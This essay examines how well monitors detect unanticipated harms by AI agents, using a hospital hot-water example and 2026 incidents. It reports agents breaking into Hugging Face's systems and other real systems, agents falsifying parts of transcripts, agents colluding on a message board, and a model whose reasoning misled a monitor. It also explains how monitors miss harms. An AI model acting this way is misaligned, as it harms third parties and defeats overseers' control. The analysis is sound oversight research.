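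A carefully written allow-list could have protected the hospital. It might let the agent set heating circuits anywhere between 30 and 70°C but require at least 60°C for the hot-water tank. Whoever writes this rule has to know about *Legionella*, but the software that enforces it only has to check the temperature setting. An allow-list can therefore prevent harm in a domain that its author understands well, or keep the agent out of one that its author never considered. It offers much less protection when the author grants access without knowing the dangers, as happened at the hospital.

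### Is scope easier to judge than consequences?

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo favour AI systems that act only within the tasks people give them. They suggest that users evaluate the systems' behaviour and that training penalise any action beyond the delegated task, even a desirable one. They argue that judging whether an action stayed within the task is "much easier" than judging its long-term consequences.

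Their argument is convincing when an agent clearly does something other than what it was asked to do. If a user asks for a summary of some emails and the agent starts changing passwords, a monitor can detect the mismatch without knowing what the passwords protect. Such a check could also have caught the agent that enabled password logins for a whole system. Such checks are also relevant to several 2026 incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators had authorised.

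The hospital's agent, by contrast, did what it was told. Its 45°C command is out of scope if the task was to save energy without endangering patients, which is presumably what the hospital wanted. Tallinn and Ngo would probably accept that interpretation, because they want AI systems to interpret a task in context, as people do, and not just literally. But a monitor would have to detect the danger to patients before it could classify the command as out of scope, so judging scope is no longer easier than judging consequences.

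A strict scope check can also prevent an agent from helping. Suppose an agent asked to cut the energy bill finds another hot-water tank already at 45°C. Raising it to 60°C would protect patients, but a strict check would block this because it would increase energy use and is unrelated to the task. Tallinn and Ngo accept such limits because they keep a clear boundary between systems that carry out delegated tasks and fully autonomous ones. Their ideal system would not take helpful actions outside its task or actively stop its user from making a series of bad choices. An agent could still help by reporting the cold tank and asking for permission to heat it, provided that it recognised the danger.

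### Combining the three signals

Using all three signals would catch more harm than using any one of them. An agent that breaks into another company's server may well do something unusual, damaging and unauthorised. A monitor with little knowledge of servers could stop the agent by detecting any one of the three.

The hospital case is more difficult because the harmful command closely resembles a harmless one. Suppose the agent also lowers the temperature of a sealed heating circuit from 60 to 45°C. The hospital has permitted both changes, and both are small, easy to reverse, and ordinary for an agent that saves energy.

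| Signal | Hot-water tank | Sealed heating circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | Low | Low |
| Impact, without a model of bacteria | Low | Low |
| Authorisation | Permitted | Permitted |

If the signals have the same values for both commands, no rule for combining them can stop one and approve the other. Lowering the thresholds would stop both. The hospital could require approval for every temperature change, which would be safer but leave the agent with little to do on its own. The reviewer would then have to know which system supplies the showers and why that matters.

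## What have monitors in use caught and missed?

AI companies employ people to review what their monitors flag, and since 2025 some have published part of what those reviews found. Most of the published cases involve hacking, which developers had long planned for. Only a few show how well a monitor detects harms its designers had not planned for.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer. The company built classifiers to detect the kinds of misuse it anticipated, but it also expected kinds it couldn't yet identify, and misuse that would look harmless in any single interaction. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

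Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads one interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the overall pattern of use and cites typical interactions.
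3. The prompt defines tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the activity to a tier. The prompt also tells the model to flag overtly harmful activity that the definitions don't cover.
4. Staff read the reports that the tiers put first. If a report seems to show a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

A click farm should show up in the second step, because the report covers hundreds of similar clicks instead of one.

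Staff compared the first-step summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. But a rating of completeness depends on what the rater considers important. Someone who didn't know about *Legionella* might accept "the agent lowered several temperature settings to save energy" as a full account of the hospital case, although it leaves out the tank and the 45°C setting.

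The system also flagged some users' attempts to buy components and precursors (chemical ingredients) for explosives, which the definitions of harm didn't mention. This is evidence that a general monitor can catch harms outside its definitions, but it is a fairly easy case, since the danger of explosives is widely known and the purchases themselves point to it.

Sumers and colleagues gave no recall figure for unlisted harms, so we can't tell from the explosives case how many other such harms the system missed. They measured precision and recall for the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgements, but published no numbers. The reviewers also started from the summaries, so if a summary left out the danger, they had no reason to read further, and the miss would not have counted against the system.

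Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful activity found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The monitor therefore had few serious harms, listed or unlisted, to detect.

The paper introducing CUAHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, found that these agents are harder to monitor than chatbots. One likely reason is that the harm in a chatbot's answer is in the text itself, while an agent's click or command may lead to harm that isn't visible in the action.

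Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which summarises interactions from many users and groups similar ones into clusters without using a list of harms. It gives a broader view of what people do with the models than hierarchical summarisation, which examines individual users closely. Anthropic could learn from a new cluster of agents adjusting boilers, for example, that agents had entered a field for which it had no module. Somebody would still have to realise that adjusting boilers can be dangerous, and interactions from a single hospital probably wouldn't form a cluster.

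### What the laboratories run now

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that describes how it monitors AI use inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on that document, lists two monitors and the share of traffic each one checks. Both are prompted Claude models that read records after the event.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it reads | Share checked |
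| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | The reply | All |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | The reply | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the reply | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | The prompt and the reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

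A second stage filters out likely false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. Coverage is high for the most common agents but very low elsewhere, at 0.2%, or one request in 500. According to ai.rud.is, the report acknowledges that monitoring doesn't reach all agent use. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic already wanted wider coverage in April, when its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview listed it among planned improvements.

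These monitors are general models with a fairly narrow purpose. Anthropic built the Opus 4.8 monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage and, beyond that, unusually reckless actions. An honest mistake with a boiler by an employee's agent would probably be neither.

The sampling rates describe the system before Anthropic expanded it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its strongest agents. The company had also built a classifier that works in real time during evaluations. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built this special-purpose monitor after the harm had occurred.

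Anthropic also plans to keep customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests. ai.rud.is reports that the company has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the accounts' owners, and that it caught several of them only by examining many requests over time. These cases support the reasoning behind hierarchical summarisation, and they involve a more serious harm than click fraud.

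OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judging actions one at a time. When staff tried a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the combined result.

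OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the entire trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is closer to a scope check than a prediction of harm, so it would have little to flag in the hospital.

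OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, but OpenAI published no rates. It rated every missed action low-severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a shared computing system. The command timed out and had no effect, which may explain the low rating, but a monitor that checks commands before they run can't rely on a time-out.

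### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

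OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. But other monitoring was running, and people inside the company saw signs of trouble weeks earlier. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What came to light | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
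| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of an internal software store | Responders found that the store had an intruder with administrator powers and took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
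| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, connected it with Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection 12 days after the agents had reached the internet and about eight weeks after the first sighting. By then the victim, Hugging Face, had announced the attack. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack.

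The three alerts at OpenAI came from a network scan, a crash and odd account activity. These are ordinary signals in computer security, and they worked without any judgement about what the agents were trying to do, which supports using simple novelty detection. But the June 27 alert also shows what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap between abnormal and harmful activity. The responders correctly identified the source, learned that agents were using a software store as a message board, and still let the run continue.

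That was a failure to recognise harm, though by people rather than an automated monitor. Hacking was an anticipated domain and the whole purpose of the evaluation. But leaving notes for other agents in a software store was a new kind of behaviour within that domain, and nobody seems to have had a rule for how seriously to take it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the episode as warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

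Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on. Automated monitors flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In both companies, the correct alarm had already reached a person, so better recall would not have been enough.

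A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had much clearer evidence than the security tool did. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the incident, it found that the model most involved had increasingly probed its surroundings during training. The model's rate of sharing things it shouldn't have with other agents had also risen sharply. The records already contained this evidence, but OpenAI quantified it only once it knew from the incident what to look for.

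### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI tested some of its customer safeguards on records from the evaluation. It reports that the classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' replies as unsafe. "Auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI describes the auto-review result as preliminary.

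The classifier result is less impressive than it sounds because the evaluation asked the agents to exploit software flaws, so a classifier for hacking should flag even an agent that does exactly what it was told. It would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the entire evaluation, which is why OpenAI had turned such classifiers off. The auto-review result is more relevant, but without a false-positive rate on well-behaved agents, it is hard to say how well the reviewing model distinguished them from misbehaving ones.

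Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. METR did not check OpenAI's report or investigate OpenAI's response, so the dates in the table rest on the company's account.

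### Incidents that nobody was watching

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts, where it found incidents of its own. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

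The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident there in August. That incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

Most of this delay doesn't show whether a monitor could have recognised the harm, because Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It named third-party evaluations as the largest gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company can hardly rely on noticing serious misbehaviour in its logs if it noticed these incidents only because of events at OpenAI. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's coverage, but it doesn't show how well the monitors judge the transcripts they review.

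Several other cases from 2026 also belong under missing monitoring:

- An Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. Neither that agent nor the helpers it started were under monitoring, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.
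- A setting meant for internal use had turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting also disabled the log of flags. A later review found no evidence of worrying misuse.
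- The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing the usual safeguards and deliberately allowing internet access. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets. ai.rud.is counts 19 such actions, of which 17 were by Claude Mythos 5.

The contractors' case is a useful reminder that even an excellent module has no value while it is off.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

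This is reassuring about unauthorised internet access, the only harm the first scan looked for. A transcript with a different kind of harm would have reached Claude only if it also contained a web address or something similar. "Set device 0417 to 45" would not have passed the first stage. So even a search through hundreds of millions of transcripts can depend on a list of harms.

### What the monitors did when Anthropic replayed the incidents

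Anthropic then ran existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, which gives the best available evidence on recognition. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into other people's systems, then stopped when it identified them as real.

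The table shows how much of each transcript the monitors flagged. Auto mode is a classifier that checks actions before they run in products such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The offline monitor is the system built on Opus 4.8 that samples internal traffic.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
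| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions | Flagged, but no rate published | About 50% of actions during the attack |

The cyber classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. When their input included the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Many of the flagged actions came before the models had reached the internet. The classifiers detected hacking very well, but the harm in these incidents came from hacking the wrong systems. They would have flagged Claude just as much if it had stayed inside the exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations.

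Auto mode has the broader task of stopping actions that could be harmful and the user may not have wanted. It did well on two transcripts and badly on the third. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the 7%: the internal model's actions looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. An exception written to avoid false alarms may therefore have applied to a real attack.

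The low rate matters because auto mode lets the agent continue after a block and asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would happen less than once in 1,200 actions on average (1,200 × 0.07³ ≈ 0.4). At 55%, any three consecutive actions would have about a one in six chance of all being blocked. Real blocks probably come in clusters, so auto mode might have asked the user to step in sooner than this estimate suggests.

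The offline monitor's failure to recognise Mythos 5's attack as harmful is the clearest failure of this kind. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

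The monitor evidently had enough knowledge of malicious software to recognise the attack. Its mistake was about whether the systems were real, and it relied for that information on the agent it was supposed to check. This is a failure of what Jones, Wray and Laird call information quality. Something similar could happen in the hospital if the agent wrongly stated in its reasoning that the tank supplied only a sealed heating circuit. Even a monitor with a perfect understanding of *Legionella* might then approve 45°C.

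A related experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

An agent's reasoning can still help a monitor catch harmful actions. In the Hugging Face attack, agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their tasks. In the incident with the internal research model, only the model's reasoning revealed the harm. The offline monitor flagged the incident after the model had noticed the harm and written about it, but didn't flag the tool calls or their results. Anthropic thinks the monitor may have missed these because the harm is hard to see from the transcript alone, and concludes that it would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the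 harm.

This third case, though about hacking, is the closest to the hospital hot water case. The actions looked like normal work, their effects on other people were hard to see in the text, and the monitor relied on the agent to point those effects out. An agent that lowers the tank to 45°C without connecting this to *Legionella* will not point out the risk.

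## Must a monitor know as much as the agent it watches?

The monitor in Anthropic's third incident flagged the harm only after the agent had written about it. If detecting harm takes general knowledge, giving the monitor as much knowledge as the agent could help, but it would also make the two systems more alike, and similar systems may miss the same things. There are four possibilities for the hospital's 45°C command.

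| | Monitor connects 45°C with *Legionella* | Monitor doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent connects 45°C with *Legionella* | The monitor can flag the command | The agent has information that the monitor lacks |
| Agent doesn't | The monitor catches an honest mistake | Nobody notices until patients fall ill |

If the agent has connected an action to a possible harm but the monitor hasn't, the monitor has to get that information from the agent. If neither has made the connection, the agent can't reveal it, and only a monitor with different knowledge would help.

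### Supervision tools and recursive supervision

Tallinn and Ngo distinguish two ways of using AI to supervise AI. A supervision tool extends a person's own judgement. Recursive supervision gives the job to another AI, which may itself need supervision from a third.

Tallinn and Ngo's first example of a tool is a reward model, which is trained to imitate people's evaluations of AI behaviour. It can then score billions of steps that no person has time to read, and early experiments needed surprisingly little human feedback. But when people stopped supplying new evaluations, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviours that the reward models still scored highly. They conclude that people will probably have to keep evaluating AI behaviour as it expands into new domains.

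They suggest that end users supply these evaluations, because users see what the AI does and can respond quickly when it does something new. This should work well for visible mistakes, such as a misunderstood instruction. But in the hospital, the person who asked for savings would see a lower energy bill and might rate the agent highly for months. People also misjudge things they can see. In one experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball, and it learned to hold its claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

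Today's general monitors fall between the two types. A prompted model that picks out transcripts for staff to read is mostly a tool, while one that blocks actions by itself in fields where nobody has evaluated its judgement is closer to a delegate. Some recursive supervision may arise without anyone designing it, as when one self-driving car notices another driving erratically. A maintenance agent in the hospital might similarly report that the taps are running cool.

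### Seeing everything and understanding less

An overseer can read a complete record of an agent's actions and still miss what the agent understands about them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat (2016), describes an agent A that chooses an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B. This reward is B's estimate of the action's true value, U(y). If the estimate reflects everything A knows about that value, A gets the most reward by doing what B wants. But A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has, even if B is smarter.

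The entry illustrates this with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the overseer wants a string that SHA-256 produces from an input beginning with 111:

1. The agent picks 100 random bits, x, and puts 111 in front of them.
2. It applies SHA-256 and hands over the result, y.
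3. The overseer has to decide whether y came from such an input or whether the agent simply made up 256 bits.

The two kinds of string look the same. Trying every possible x would require 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a trillion calculations a second, that would take 40 billion years. An overseer a thousand times faster would still need 40 million years, although the agent did the work in an instant. But if the agent reveals x, the overseer can confirm the answer with one calculation.

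Now suppose the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from any such input. An honest agent picks 256 bits at random and has nothing to reveal. A dishonest agent could reveal the x that proves its string is bad, but has no reason to. According to a comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, the overseer can easily reward the agent for justifying a good answer in the first version, but in the second only bad answers have a short proof.

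Judging harm is more like the second version. One page of guidance can show that storing a hospital's hot water at 45°C is dangerous, but no single page could show that a command has no harmful consequences. Asking an agent why its action is safe may therefore produce a list of true but irrelevant reasons, when the monitor needs to know what is wrong with the action.

The comparison exaggerates the monitor's difficulty in one respect. Only the agent has x, but the facts about *Legionella* are public, so a monitor can find them without the agent's help. The monitor also needs only what the agent knows about whether the action is good, not all of the agent's abilities.

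A cautious monitor could reject every action whose reasons it can't follow. This would be safe, but it would also block useful actions, since an agent may learn from experience that a setting works well without anyone being able to explain why.

### Paying for explanations

Christiano considered rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good actions. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two rewards can conflict, because a good explanation may lower the overseer's opinion of the action and so reduce the agent's reward for it.

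*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a different incentive, based on Jeremy Bentham's advice to make punishments larger when they are less certain. If the overseer has even a small chance p of detecting a forbidden action, it can set the penalty in inverse proportion to p. For an action that gains the agent g, the expected reward is negative whenever:

p × penalty > g

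If g is 1 and the overseer detects one forbidden action in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 1,000.

False alarms could easily ruin this scheme. If the same detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, each harmless action brings an average penalty of 20, and the agent does best by doing nothing. The scheme also deters only actions the agent knows are forbidden.

### Giving the monitor more time

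A less capable monitor can partly compensate by spending longer on each action. Judging a plan is also often easier than making one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking at each row, column and box.

Jessicat's entry uses Sudoku to show a limit of this advantage. Suppose a very large puzzle has many solutions, and the agent fills in only part of the grid. The overseer can check that no number breaks a rule yet, but not whether the rest of the grid can be completed. It can find its own solutions, but most won't match the agent's numbers. A monitor that checks actions before they run has the same difficulty with an unfinished trajectory. It can ask for the whole plan, as the overseer can ask for the whole grid, but agents often change their plans as they work.

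Extra time is most useful if the monitor spends it gathering information. With five minutes, even a modest model could look up device 0417 and read the guidance on hot water. It would then know more about the tank than an agent that hadn't looked. If the agent issues 2,000 commands a day, checking each one for five minutes would take 167 hours, which would keep seven copies of the monitor running around the clock. That may be affordable, but the checks would delay every command by five minutes.

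No realistic amount of time would reverse SHA-256, and time doesn't help a monitor that stops looking because a command seems routine.

### Questions and debates

A monitor can also question the agent, or have a second system argue against it. In Debate, a technique proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which was more persuasive. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In theory, both learn to make arguments that are hard to rebut.

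In the hospital example, one system would argue that the 45°C command is safe and the other that it is harmful. The second system is rewarded for finding objections, an incentive that an agent defending its own action lacks. The judge only has to follow the argument about *Legionella*, without having thought of the risk itself.

Tallinn and Ngo identify two bottlenecks: how easily the debaters can find flaws in a deceptive argument, and how accurately people can judge accusations of deception. Cross-examination might help, as might testing claims in the real world, such as by measuring the temperature at a few of the hospital's taps. Debate wouldn't solve the second version of the one-way-function puzzle, though, because an opponent that hasn't seen x can't find it either. And if neither debater connects the tank with bacteria, they may argue about scalding instead.

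*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises further doubts. It discusses AI agents that do safety research, but much of its argument also applies to monitors. The paper notes that debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, some of which still require judgement. Whether the tank supplies the showers is a question of fact, but experts may disagree about how likely a patient is to fall ill and whether the savings justify any risk at all. Breaking up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

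### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought can use the agent's knowledge of the domain. If the agent writes "45°C risks *Legionella*, but the saving is large", a monitor with little knowledge of microbiology can flag the command and check the claim.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured the legibility of such reasoning (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time did well on both when working on difficult problems. But suppose the hospital's agent writes "The tank uses the most energy, so lowering its temperature saves the most." This is legible and fully explains the command, but it doesn't mention patients. Good scores show that the monitor can see how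 the agent reached its decision, but the agent may still not have considered the danger.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the same limit mathematically. It uses X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output. Reading the reasoning can help a monitor detect a property such as harm only if the conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) is above zero, which means that the reasoning reveals something about the output that the prompt doesn't. If an agent is equally likely to choose 45°C or 60°C, and its reasoning always shows which it will choose, this quantity is 1 bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it is 0.

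The paper defines an ideal monitor as one that predicts the agent's outputs perfectly from its reasoning and applies a judge, g, to each possible output:

P(Y | X, Z) = average of g(Y | X, O) over the outputs that the agent would produce

Even this ideal monitor depends on g. If g rates 45°C as harmless, the monitor will rate the plan as harmless, even if it reads the agent's mind perfectly. In the hospital example, the monitor already sees the command, so learning which temperature the agent will choose adds nothing. The agent's reasoning helps only if it contains claims about the consequences, and those claims may be wrong, as when Mythos 5 insisted that the internet was a simulation.

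Models' reasoning also seems to be becoming a weaker source of information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information, and it could sometimes avoid detection in adversarial tests. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra oversteps security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company still monitors reasoning internally and has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

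Part of the concern is Astra's architecture, a looped transformer, which can do more of its computation internally by passing data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might go further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

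Further training may be able to reverse some of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, the added stage restored most or all of the lost information. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged reasoning. This training strengthens the link between what a model writes and what it does, but it can't make the model write about a danger that played no part in its decision.

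Tools that examine a model's internal computations might eventually reduce the dependence on written reasoning. The research group ARC lists one possible tool, a method for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

All these methods rely on what the agent or an opponent knows, so they don't help if every system involved has the same gap in its knowledge. A shared gap becomes more likely as the monitor gets more similar to the agent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make correlated errors because they share weights, architectures, data and training methods. In their example, ten research papers all suggest that a new model is safe, but if they rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide far less reassurance than ten independent results would. Ten monitors that approve the same command also provide far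 less reassurance if they share a mistaken assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure these correlations, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does. It compares the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

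Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent and the monitor each overlook a share m of dangers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both overlook is:

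m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Dangers that both overlook | Agent's oversights that the monitor catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. The 0.77 figure comes from probability forecasts, so it may not apply to yes-or-no judgements of harm. All the models in these studies are also now old.

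Multiple-choice results may also overstate how much ignorance models share. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as might happen if the questions depended on the same fact. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one small model. Little structure beyond overall skill remained after Ali corrected for this preference.

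A monitor can also overrate an agent that is similar to it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Like Kim and Garg's team, they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

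Using the same model as both agent and monitor brings a further risk. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models tend to rate an action more favourably when the prompt presents it as their own, either by saying so or by placing it in their earlier output. If this happens only with actions the model actually produced, tests on prepared transcripts will make the monitor look better than it is. An operator can at least run the monitor in a fresh session, with nothing to suggest who produced the action.

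A monitor with the same weights as the agent won't necessarily make all the same mistakes. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, for instance, were better than the original at recognising real systems. A copy of the hospital's agent might likewise identify the *Legionella* risk if its only task were to look for danger. The copy could catch a risk the agent overlooked, but not one that depends on a fact missing from their training data.

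A weaker monitor with different training may be better at supplying facts the agent lacks than a stronger monitor that resembles the agent. Goel and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models improved more when the two were less alike. So a small model trained on building regulations and accident reports might know relevant facts that a much more capable agent doesn't.

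### A general monitor without goals

A monitor as capable as the agent could also be dangerous if it had goals of its own. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, meant to avoid this. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system is meant to model the world without having goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's action causes harm, and the operator would block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

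The estimate combines several theories, weighted by how well each fits the data:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

With invented numbers, suppose the system has three theories about device 0417.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm at 45°C | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sealed heating circuit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A hot-water tank with working disinfection | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
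| A hot-water tank without disinfection | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |

The total is 0.062, so a threshold of 0.01 would stop the command even though the most likely theory is harmless. This is attractive in an unanticipated domain, because uncertainty leads to caution and shows the operator what to look up.

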